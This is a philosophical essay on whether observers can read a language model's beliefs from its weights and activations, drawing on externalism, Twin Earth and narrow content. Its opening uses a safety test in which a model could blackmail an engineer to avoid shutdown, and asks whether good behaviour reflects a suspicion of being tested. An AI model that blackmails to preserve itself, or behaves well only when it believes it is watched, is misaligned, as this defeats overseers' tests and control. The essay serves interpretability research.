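# Limits of interpreting another system's internal representations from outside

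## What it means to grasp another system's internal states

Interpreting another system means working out from outside what its internal states are about, including what it takes to be true, what it is aiming at, and what it has noticed but not mentioned. People constantly interpret one another, mostly by watching and listening, and philosophers have long asked how far this can go. Researchers who study neural networks now face the same question, but they can look inside the system and record everything that happens there.

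In a safety test that Anthropic runs on its language model, Claude, the model reads a simulated scenario in which it learns that a fictional engineer plans to shut it down, and also learns something compromising about that engineer. If Claude does not resort to blackmail, it might behave just as well in a real situation, or it might have believed that it was being tested. The transcript may not show which. Even if a real engineer at the company had every number that makes up the model, and recorded every number it computed while reading the scenario, she still would not know whether it believed that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a technique for turning these computed numbers into sentences, acknowledges that the researchers do not know what thoughts the numbers encode, so they cannot directly check whether the sentences are accurate.

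### Weights and activations

The engineer has two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. The activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes in going from a particular input to its output, and they change with every input.

A toy example shows how weights and activations fit together. Suppose one unit in a network receives the numbers 3 and 1, and its weights for them are 0.5 and −1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, giving 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5. This result is the unit's activation, which is passed to other units with their own weights. If the incoming numbers change to 4 and 1, the weights stay the same but the activation becomes 1. A language model does a great many calculations of this general kind, layer after layer, and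 the last layer produces a probability for each piece of text that might come next. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) puts the main activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at over 10,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of one).

The engineer can check each of these sums, but none of them is labeled. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

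### Content and attitudes

The engineer does not know the content of the model's states. A state has content when it represents some part of the world, and its content is how it represents the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that water is liquid at room temperature. Its content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the world is that way. An observer, or interpreter, is anyone who assigns content to another system's states.

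Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The printed word "cat" is a vehicle made of ink, and its content is an animal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a pattern inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The distinction matters because the engineer in the example has access to every vehicle but is asking about content.

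Her question is also about a whole proposition, which is roughly what two sentences share when they mean the same thing, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Belief is one attitude a system can take towards a proposition. Hope, doubt, desire and intention are others, and philosophers call them all propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". The engineer wants to know whether Claude believes that the scenario is a test. If Claude merely supposed that it was, to see what would follow, it would have a different attitude to the same proposition, and she would draw different conclusions about its good behaviour.

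A system's attitude toward a proposition, such as belief or desire, matters as much as the proposition itself. One of Chalmers's examples is a system that represents the members of some group as often being denied loans. The system may simply be well informed if this is a belief, but it is dangerous if this is a goal. A false belief is also a mistake, whereas a desire isn't mistaken just because it is unfulfilled.

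Attitudes can last for years or only a moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when she is actively thinking it, as she may be while watching a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is dispositional. She still has it, even asleep, somewhat as a runner who is sitting down still has the ability to run a six-minute mile. Chalmers offers a rough but useful mapping of this distinction onto neural networks, in which occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. An engineer who wants to know whether a model suspects a test right now should therefore look at its activations. A belief that Paris is the capital of France, if the model has one, would be in the weights even when the model isn't running.

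We should not expect to find each dispositional belief stored separately, though. Chalmers points out that a system that believes one thing arguably also believes "that thing or X" for any X, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. Storing information is also not enough for believing it, since a phone book stores information but has no beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point about language models, whose internal states might hold the relevant information without amounting to knowledge. Even in minds that do have beliefs, many representations are not beliefs.

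Because some readers will object to calling a machine's states "beliefs", Chalmers speaks instead of generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. He suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not we call that believing and desiring. Engineers can therefore look for these attitudes in a machine without first deciding whether it has a mind.

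### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

Chalmers distinguishes several projects that are called interpretability. He uses "explainability" for explanations such as those given to a patient about a diagnosis, and "interpretability" in the narrower sense for explanations given to scientists. Behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability uses what happens in between. A researcher who looks inside may want to know which algorithm the network is running (algorithmic interpretability) or what its internal states stand for (representational interpretability). The engineer's question is of the representational kind.

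Although Claude can write English, there is reason to look inside it, because what a model writes may leave out what matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have grown more worried about relying on outputs and written reasoning, since more of a model's thinking may appear in neither. They found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

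Williams and colleagues think people exaggerate the contrast between behaviour and mechanism. Researchers often find out what an internal part does by altering it and observing how the model's output changes, which is behavioural evidence. Odd mistakes in unusual cases can also reveal which algorithm the model is using. That seems right as a point about method, but researchers still need to study the internals, because many different algorithms can produce the same outputs on a given task, and a transcript covers only the situations someone thought to try.

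A deeper disagreement is about what a belief is. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Dispositionalists and interpretationists focus on the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps off a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. On views of this sort, according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), belief requires no particular internal structure. A representationalist would therefore say that an engineer examining a model's internal states is searching for the belief itself, while a dispositionalist would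 say she is searching for whatever produces the pattern of behaviour. Finding that would still be worthwhile, since it could tell her how the model would act in situations she has not tested.

### Concepts are not enough

Representational interpretability takes two very different forms, conceptual and propositional. Conceptual interpretability identifies which concepts are active in a system, such as *cat*, *election* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. A current example is the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the tool so that it more reliably detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

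Suppose a tool of this kind reports that *kill* and *humans* are both active. Chalmers points out that the model could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and the list of concepts would be the same. Similarly, "Mengzi repudiated Gaozi" and "Gaozi repudiated Mengzi" use identical concepts but differ in who repudiated whom. Even a reader who recovers the full proposition *Kill humans* still doesn't know whether it is the model's goal, an instruction the model has just read in a novel, or a supposition it is about to reject. Propositional interpretability has to recover both the structure of the proposition and the model's attitude toward it. Chalmers judged in 2025 that nobody had broad and reliable techniques for doing this. He proposed thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes, as a challenge to build them.

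### Four ways to fall short

Suppose that the engineer does everything right. Four quite different things could still stop her, and it is easy to confuse them.

An outside observer might be missing facts. Someone who wonders what a friend abroad thinks of a job offer has only this problem, and a letter would solve it. Neuroscientists lack many facts because they cannot record a whole brain. Chalmers writes that observers of AI systems can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts. He says "near-full" because no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt, so some facts about what a program will do may stay out of reach. Outsiders also lack the weights of models that companies keep private. Even observers who have the weights are far from having an account of the mechanism that a person could follow. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team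 has moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding such mechanisms and towards work that can help with safety sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

Even a complete set of facts about a system might leave several interpretations open. With the thermostat's full wiring diagram, the engineer could still say that it represents the room as being at 60 degrees, its own sensor as being at 60 degrees, or the heating as being needed. Each reading fits everything the thermostat does. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, two philosophers who tied belief to interpretation, held that in at least some cases incompatible interpretations are equally good and no fact settles which is right, which is called indeterminacy. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a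 conference abstract, uses indeterminacy to argue against Chalmers. If attitudes are indeterminate in this way, it argues, a record of an AI system's thoughts would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

A milder problem is non-identifiability, in which the data and criteria in use fail to single out one explanation, though better ones might. This already causes trouble in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a body of findings that standard methods produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which had not learned anything. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon and, using analyses common at the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

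A third obstacle is that the observer may have no sentence for the content, even if it is definite. Chalmers allows that some propositions may be impossible to express in either our language or the system's own, and that recording them might take new notation, which could still be imperfect. As a mild example, if a mouse has something like a map of its surroundings, the sentence "the food is north of the nest" may match the map but leave out nearly all of it. The observer could draw the map instead, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent of drawing would be for a pattern spread over 10,000 numbers.

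Finally, the other system may have an experience that the observer cannot share. A person who has never seen colour can know that her friend sees the tomato as red. She can know the word and the facts about wavelengths and eyes, and have no rival interpretation to rule out, but she has still never had the experience. Chalmers considers two remedies for perceptual content like this: giving the interpreter the experience of redness, or accepting a less rich description, such as a mathematical specification. Finding out whether a system has experiences at all is harder still, and in his view may require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. If language models have no experiences, this obstacle does not arise for them, but the other three remain.

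These limits are independent, so progress on one need not bring progress on the rest. Full knowledge of the mechanism would supply only the missing facts. It would not settle the choice between two readings that both fit the mechanism, add a word to English, or give anyone the experience of seeing red.

Examining a model's internals may not reveal everything that determines what its states represent, because some of those facts could lie outside the machine. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its surroundings. A penny's shape is arguably intrinsic, but its being in someone's pocket is not. Narrow content is content that a system's intrinsic properties fix entirely, so any exact duplicate of the system would share it. Broad content depends partly on the system's environment or history. Exact duplicates of people are hypothetical, but an engineer can copy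 a model's weights to a second machine and feed both copies the same text. A researcher with a complete record of the model's internals has everything that fixes a belief's content if that content is narrow. If it is broad, some of what fixes it is elsewhere, perhaps in the training text or the world that the text described, and studying the weights alone might not reveal it.

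## How content can depend on the environment

Externalism is the view that at least some content is broad, meaning that it depends partly on the thinker's environment, so two people who are exactly alike inside could still think different things. Internalism is the view that at least some content is narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is going on inside the thinker. Someone can hold both views, since one belief might have both kinds of content. The best-known arguments for externalism are thought experiments about duplicates, and the most famous is about water.

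### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, asks the reader to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is not H2O. It looks and tastes the same, but it has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. People there call it "water". The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows this chemistry. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head.

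When Oscar says "water", he refers to H2O, because that is what he and everyone around him drink and call by that name. His duplicate has never come across H2O, so it is hard to see how he could refer to it. He refers to XYZ instead. Because the two men are the same inside but refer to different things, Putnam concluded that what is inside them does not settle what their words refer to.

One might object that in 1750 the word applied to any liquid of that general sort, including XYZ. Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. It may take a great deal of science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, so an English speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect. His reply depends on people already using "water" for a natural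 kind, a kind whose members share some hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. Eddy Zemach, an early critic discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, complained that Putnam merely stipulates this.

Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended this argument from words to beliefs. Oscar believes that water is wet. His duplicate has a belief that plays the same role in his life, but it is a different belief because it is about XYZ. The difference affects when such beliefs are true. If each man looked at a bottle of XYZ and had the thought he would express as "there is water in that bottle", Oscar would be wrong and his duplicate would be right.

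The example is flawed because human bodies consist largely of water, so if Twin Earth has no H2O, nobody there can be an exact duplicate of Oscar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unfortunate choice of example, and Putnam gave others. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his duplicate there would mean beech by "elm", even though their bodies could be exactly alike.

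The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a real case, in which American and British English swap the words "chicory" and "endive". An American and a Briton who can't tell the two salad greens apart might be internally alike in every relevant way and still mean different plants by "chicory".

### Experts and the arthritis case

Putnam could refer to elms because other people can recognise them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy, sell and wear gold, but only a few need to know how to test for it. The rest rely on those few, which philosophers call deference. Deference differs from the outside influence in the water example, where the liquid itself determined what "water" referred to and there were no experts to consult.

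In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) built an argument on deference alone. It starts with a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a fair amount about it, including that stiff joints are a symptom and that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he takes the doctor's word for it.

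Burge then asks us to imagine the same man living in a different community. His body and medical history are the same, and he has heard the same words at the same moments. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. He tells his doctor his fear in the same words.

According to Burge, the man in this second story has no beliefs about arthritis. He never acquired the concept, because nobody he learned the word from used it for arthritis. His belief is about the wider range of ailments and may well be true, whereas his belief in the first story was false. The beliefs differ only because other people used a word differently. The doctors' replies would also differ, but they can't explain the difference in belief, since Burge notes that the man could have dropped dead as soon as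 he had spoken.

This argument applies to more concepts than Putnam's because it doesn't depend on hidden chemical differences. Burge also used it for the concepts of a sofa and a contract, and it would presumably work for the concept of a safety test, since people could define one in more than one way.

If these arguments are right, even a complete molecular description of a person would not be enough to determine what he believes, since it would be equally true of a duplicate who uses "elm" to mean beech. An observer would also have to find out where he lives and how the people around him talk, which is usually easy.

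### Changing one's thoughts without noticing

A further thought experiment, which PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes, casts doubt on whether Oscar himself could tell us what he is thinking. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth without his knowledge. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. Externalists often say that as he goes on living there, drinking XYZ and talking about it with his new neighbours, his word and his concept will gradually come to refer to XYZ instead, without his noticing. As Burge himself accepted in a 1988 paper, which *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quotes, the thoughts would feel no different.

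Paul Boghossian argued that if content depends on the environment, we may not know our own thoughts. If Oscar can't tell a thought about H2O from a thought about XYZ, he doesn't seem to know which one he is having.

Burge replied that you can know what you are thinking without comparing it with other things you might have been thinking. When Oscar judges "I am thinking that water is wet", the judgement includes the thought it is about. Whatever "water" refers to in the thought, it refers to the same thing in the judgement, so he can't get it wrong. Burge compared this with perception, where we can know by looking that there is a barn in front of us without first checking all the conditions that make such knowledge possible, such as the absence of fake barn fronts nearby.

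Boghossian pointed out that the reply works for thoughts a person is having at that moment, but not for lasting beliefs and desires, or for fear, since judging that you are afraid doesn't make you afraid. It doesn't cover past thoughts either. If someone told Oscar that he had been moved, but not when, he could not say whether his thoughts last year were about H2O or XYZ, even though he had forgotten nothing.

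I would add that what Burge secures is of little use to anyone else.

Oscar can be certain that he is thinking about water and still be unable to tell an observer which liquid that is, so asking him would not give her the fact about his surroundings that her description lacks.

### How philosophers have responded

The externalists Burge and Robert Stalnaker hold that all or nearly all mental content is broad, and they doubt that narrow content is a useful notion. The more modest claim that most thoughts depend partly on a person's surroundings began as a minority view, but few philosophers now deny it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*.

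Gabriel Segal and Tim Crane do deny it. Segal points to concepts of kinds that don't exist, such as ghosts, or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists reasoned with the concept of phlogiston and acted on it, though there was no phlogiston for it to depend on. If that concept could guide thought and action without depending on the environment, Segal suspects that the concept of water can too. Externalists can answer with another imaginary planet, Dry Earth, where people see only holograms of water and mistake them for real water. Intuitively, their word "water" refers to nothing, and their concept differs from ours for that reason.

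Segal also thinks it odd to credit Burge's patient with the concept of arthritis, since the man doesn't realise that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Segal thinks the man has a concept of his own, which English has no word for, and that he has it in both communities. Crane argues similarly that the man would be disposed to behave in the same ways in both, so his beliefs are the same. But the man gives up his view when the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he had been trying to think about the same disease as the doctor. Segal could reply that the man has only learned how other people use the word.

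These disputes depend heavily on intuitions about imaginary cases, and people's intuitions differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental philosophers got differing answers when they tested such cases. The chicory example is a useful check because it doesn't involve imaginary planets, but it supports broad content only if we agree that deference can fix what someone thinks as well as what her words mean.

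Many philosophers accept both kinds of content. They agree that Oscar and his duplicate have different beliefs in the ordinary sense, but think the two men also share something that should count as content. Jerry Fodor argued for this by considering what causes behaviour. Both men are thirsty and reach for the glass, and the same thing inside them seems to explain why. If beliefs cause behaviour because of their content, and only what is inside a person can move his arm, the two men must share some kind of content. Burge replied that we often classify causes by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be similar enough for a surgeon to swap them, but it would still be reasonable to count them as different organs.

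### Whether AI systems get content from outside

Some philosophers think externalism supports the view that AI systems can have states with content, even though these systems have never drunk water or climbed an elm. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks why that number is a judgement about her credit. The bank shows her the network's calculations, and she points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it means, but nobody can tell her.

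Cappelen and Dever argue that much interpretability research goes wrong by searching for content in the details of the computation. They compare content to the value of a banknote, which comes from how people use the note rather than from its molecules. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and the bank uses its output as a credit score. Facts of this kind could make its output of 550 a judgement about Lucie's credit even if nobody ever understands the calculation.

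Cappelen and Dever do not think existing theories will work for AI as they stand. An externalist might say that a person's visual experience represents a snake partly because his ancestors had to avoid snakes, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to remove what is peculiar to humans while keeping enough detail for the theory to be informative. For guidance they borrow Timothy Williamson's idea that the right interpretation is the one that credits the system with the most knowledge. Suppose Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and thinks "she is kind, brave and honest". Bea is none of these things, but a stranger in New Zealand is all three. Taking "she" to mean the stranger would make more of Alex's beliefs true, but he would know nothing about her. He does know that Bea is in front of him, so on this view his thought is about Bea.

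The comparison with money seems right for SmartCredit's final score, but it helps less with 13,483. A banknote has one value, and everyone uses it in much the same way. A network has many internal states, which nobody uses for anything. They all share the same training history, so we can't tell from that history alone which state represents Lucie's income and which her late payments. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states may partly determine content, but those states would have to determine much of it for an engineer to know what a model is thinking at a particular moment.

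### Inheriting reference from training text

A language model has a more direct link to the world than SmartCredit, because its training data consists of words that people have already used to talk about things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. If ants happened to trace it in the sand, it would not be about anyone. But suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to a friend after reading one short article that contained only that sentence. His claim is false, because it was Gödel who proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

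Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Like Luke, it has never met Peano. A common objection to saying that the model refers to him is that models have access only to the form of words, and form alone does not fix what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in the training text already have histories that connect them to things, and these histories count whether or not the model has access to them. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They think its fairly ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled this.

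Gary Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history alone can't determine exactly what it refers to. The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since wherever there was water there was also oxygen. Appealing to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke's work, but Ostertag points out that Kripke required each person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the same point against Mandelkern and Linzen.

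Whether a model can have that intention is therefore important. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open, but they warn against asking more of models than of small children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald avoid the question in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) by arguing that words can get their reference by being copies. On their view, even a simple program that picks single words at random from a text would refer to Shakespeare in this derivative way when it printed "Shakespeare".

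If that is right, reference is easy to achieve, and we learn little about what is going on inside a model from the fact that its words refer. Nobody would look for beliefs about Shakespeare in a program that picks words at random, even if its output included his name. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves separate the question of whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that inherited reference does not explain how a model would have to be organised internally for that reference to guide its behaviour, which is what an engineer studying activations most needs to know.

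It can also be unclear which meanings a model has inherited. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, because its training text is so varied. If a model that has learned from both American and British recipes writes "chicory", there may be no fact about which plant it means unless the conversation settles it. Usage might also shift, since people now read a great deal of text written by models. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how this changes the shared practices that give words their meaning. If a model's content depends on what experts mean now, rather than on what they meant when it was trained, then its content, like Oscar's, could change while its weights stayed the same.

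### What this means for reading a model

Chalmers considers the objection that externalism makes a model's attitudes difficult to read, because they would depend partly on its surroundings. He offers three responses. The observer can also use facts about the environment to interpret the system, though it is not obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. She can settle for narrow content, which Chalmers believes all mental states have alongside their broad content, and which may be enough for many purposes. Or she can mix the two, using facts about the environment where she has them and a more neutral description where she doesn't. For example, instead of reporting that a system believes there is water in the glass, she could report that it believes the glass contains "the clear liquid around here", which usually loses little.

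The blackmail test shows how these replies might work in practice. Suppose the engineer running the test puts one copy of a model in the simulation, where the engineer it reads about is fictional, and another copy in a real office, where by coincidence it reads the same words. Each copy computes the same activations. If the models have thoughts at all, an externalist could say that the second copy is thinking about a real person and the first is not. The engineer running the test can easily add that fact, because she set up the simulation. But she can predict what the copies will do from what they share, without that fact, because with the same settings and the same random choices they will write the same messages.

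She would need the wider facts to say whether a copy's beliefs were true, or whom its message could hurt. Chalmers's neutral descriptions are also only relatively narrow. If Burge is right about how many words depend on experts for their meaning, "liquid" may be one of them, so replacing "water" with a description in ordinary English might not remove all dependence on the environment.

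## Narrow content as a description, a role or a function

Oscar's beliefs are about H2O, while those of his duplicate on Twin Earth are about XYZ. Anyone who thinks the two men still share a narrow content has to say what that content is and why we should want it. We might want it to help explain what causes behaviour, or how people can contradict themselves without being irrational.

### Fodor's argument from causal powers

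Fodor gave his argument from the causes of behaviour in the book *Psychosemantics* (1987), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in three premises:

1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers, meaning what it can bring about, are intrinsic to it.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, since exact duplicates can differ in it.

If all three are true, the content that makes Oscar reach for a glass cannot be broad, so his thoughts must have narrow content as well.

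Critics mostly attack the claim that causal powers are intrinsic. One reason to believe it is that causes act locally. The chemistry of a lake can affect what Oscar does only by changing something in Oscar. Another reason is that we judge powers by comparing things in the same surroundings. An astronaut on the Moon may easily lift a weight that her brother on Earth cannot, but that doesn't make her stronger. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O when he turns on a tap and his duplicate gets XYZ, but they would get the same liquid from the same tap.

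Fodor supported the claim with an example about a coin, which *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan, 1991) examines. In the example, every particle in the universe is an H-particle while Fodor's dime is heads up and a T-particle while it is tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle from one kind to the other without changing what any particle does. Physicists would be foolish to sort particles this way, and Fodor thought psychologists would make the same mistake if they sorted Oscar's thoughts and his duplicate's into different kinds.

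Tyler Burge agrees that causes act locally, but he denies that we must therefore classify them by their local properties. A doctor, for example, can classify a burn as sunburn because the sun caused it, although all the damage is in the skin. Burge also argues that psychologists already classify mental states partly by their relations to the environment, and he cites David Marr's theory of vision as an example. Egan and Gabriel Segal dispute this reading of Marr.

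Egan thinks that H-particles are useless because they explain nothing, and that their dependence on a distant coin is not a fault in itself. She imagines two physically identical answering machines. One belongs to a single person and plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The sounds are the same, but a linguist would count them as different messages. So we can have good reason to classify the behavior of two systems differently even when they have the same causal powers. Egan concludes that psychologists don't have to classify states narrowly, although she expects that their goals will lead them to.

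Fodor later weakened his premise. Being a planet depends on a body's surroundings but still affects what the body does, so he looked for a test that would admit such properties and exclude broad content. Lynne Rudder Baker objects that his arguments either fail to exclude broad content or exclude all relational properties along with it.

Fodor's argument therefore does not prove that psychology needs narrow content, but broad content still seems to leave something out. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines that his trousers and his duplicate's are on fire. Each notices a swimming pool, thinks "water, thank God, puts out fires", and jumps in. It would be strange if the explanations of the two jumps had nothing in common. Block also imagines a tour bus carrying people from both planets who are alike in all relevant respects in their genes and in everything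 that has ever reached their senses. If we count only broad content, half the passengers prefer water to petrol and the other half have no attitude to water at all. A psychologist would find nothing in the passengers' bodies to explain that difference.

One could also respond by giving up on content. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich (2011) recalls using a similar argument to conclude that scientific psychologists should not talk about beliefs and desires at all. Fodor wanted narrow content partly to avoid that conclusion.

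### Pierre's two beliefs about London

Saul Kripke described a Frenchman called Pierre who grows up believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to England and picks up English from the people around him, without translating it into French. He comes to believe what he expresses as "London is not pretty", and never realises that Londres and London are the same city.

In terms of broad content, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. These beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre has not reasoned badly, and he could not discover the contradiction however carefully he thought. An observer who reported only the broad contents would make him look foolish and would struggle to predict what he will do, since he might plan a holiday in Londres while complaining about having to live in London.

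Kripke offered no solution and did not discuss narrow content. A natural response is that Pierre has two ways of thinking about one city, so his beliefs have different narrow contents, which do not conflict. Robert Stalnaker agrees that we must distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from what our sentences about London ordinarily express. But he denies that the content of Pierre's view must be narrow, since it could depend on Pierre's surroundings just as much as the meanings of our words do. Pierre's case therefore supports finer-grained content more strongly than it supports narrow content.

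Even if narrow content exists, it helps an observer only if she can identify it and then report it. The main accounts of narrow content differ in which of these two tasks they make difficult.

### Content as a description

The simplest proposal is that the narrow content of a concept is a description. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, he thinks that the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here is wet. His duplicate thinks the same. The description needs the words "around here" because they are indexical. What they pick out depends on who uses them and where, so the description picks out H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his duplicate.

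An observer could find this content fairly easily, by asking Oscar how he recognises water or by watching what he accepts as water. She could also state it, since it is already in English. But "liquid" may be broad too, since experts in another community might use it for very finely ground solids. Chalmers's neutral descriptions have the same problem. We could replace "liquid" with "stuff that flows and takes the shape of its container", but then we would have to check "stuff", "flows" and "container", and it is not clear that we would ever reach narrow words.

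Chalmers's *Twin-Earthability and Internalism* gives a test for such words. A word is Twin-Earthable if someone could use it without deferring to anybody and have a duplicate whose corresponding use of the word refers to something else. "Water" is Twin-Earthable. A purely narrow description would need words like "zero", which are not Twin-Earthable, and it is hard to see how to describe water using only those.

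The description may not have to be perfectly narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that narrowness comes in degrees, and gives the example of a person looking at an apple. If someone had cut away everything except the side facing her, she would no longer be seeing an apple, though nothing inside her would have changed. She would still be seeing the facing surface of an apple, so that is a narrower description of her state. It is not completely narrow, because the apple could be wax. One content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a stranger world to find a duplicate of her who lacks it. An observer who only wants to compare systems in fairly ordinary surroundings may never need completely narrow content.

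### Content as a role in reasoning

Block identifies narrow content with conceptual role, which is the part a state plays in reasoning and deciding, so his proposal does not need a description. He compares this to the culinary role of herring. Herring have many causes and effects, but their culinary role includes only those that affect human dining or result from it. Similarly, conceptual role includes only how a state combines with other states to lead from what a system senses to what it does.

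Suppose an observer finds a symbol, *, that a system uses to join its internal sentences together. She doesn't know what any of the sentences mean, but she can tell which ones the system believes. For any two sentences P and Q, she sees this pattern:

- When the system believes P and believes Q, it tends to come to believe P*Q.
- When it believes P*Q, it tends to come to believe P.
- When it believes P*Q, it tends to come to believe Q.

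"And" is the meaning that fits how the symbol is used. Someone who believes the combined sentence believes both parts, and someone who believes both parts believes the combined sentence. "Or" fails the first condition, because someone who believes that it is raining or snowing does not go on to conclude that it is raining. "Because" meets the first condition but fails the second, since someone can believe that it is raining and that it is cold without thinking that one explains the other.

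The pattern also determines when P*Q is true, provided that the system's steps never lead from truth to falsehood. If P and Q are both true, P*Q must be true, or the first step would lead to a falsehood. If P is false, P*Q must be false, or the second step would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The third step gives the same result for Q. So P*Q is true when both parts are true and false otherwise, which is how logicians define "and". The observer has worked this out without knowing anything about the system's environment.

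However, real systems make mistakes. Rules of inference specify which steps are correct, but the observer has recorded only the steps the system tends to take. If the system sometimes believes P*Q but fails to conclude Q, it may mean something slightly different by *, or it may have reasoned badly. She may not be able to determine which from her record of causes and effects.

Words for things in the world are harder to define by inference than "and". Block asks whether two people mean different things by "tiger" if only one of them infers "dangerous" from it, and whether it would matter more if they disagreed about "animal". If we count only the inferences that define a word and leave out ordinary beliefs, such as that a cat can probably purr, then on Block's account "cat" and "dog" end up with the same meaning.

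If we count all the inferences instead, we get holism, the view that each state has its content because of its connections to all or nearly all the others. On this view, when someone learns that a particular tiger is tame, her concept of a tiger changes. Her concept of danger changes too, because it is connected to her concept of a tiger, and so do the concepts connected to danger. To know exactly what one state meant, an observer would have to follow these connections through the whole system, and might have to start again whenever the system learned something new.

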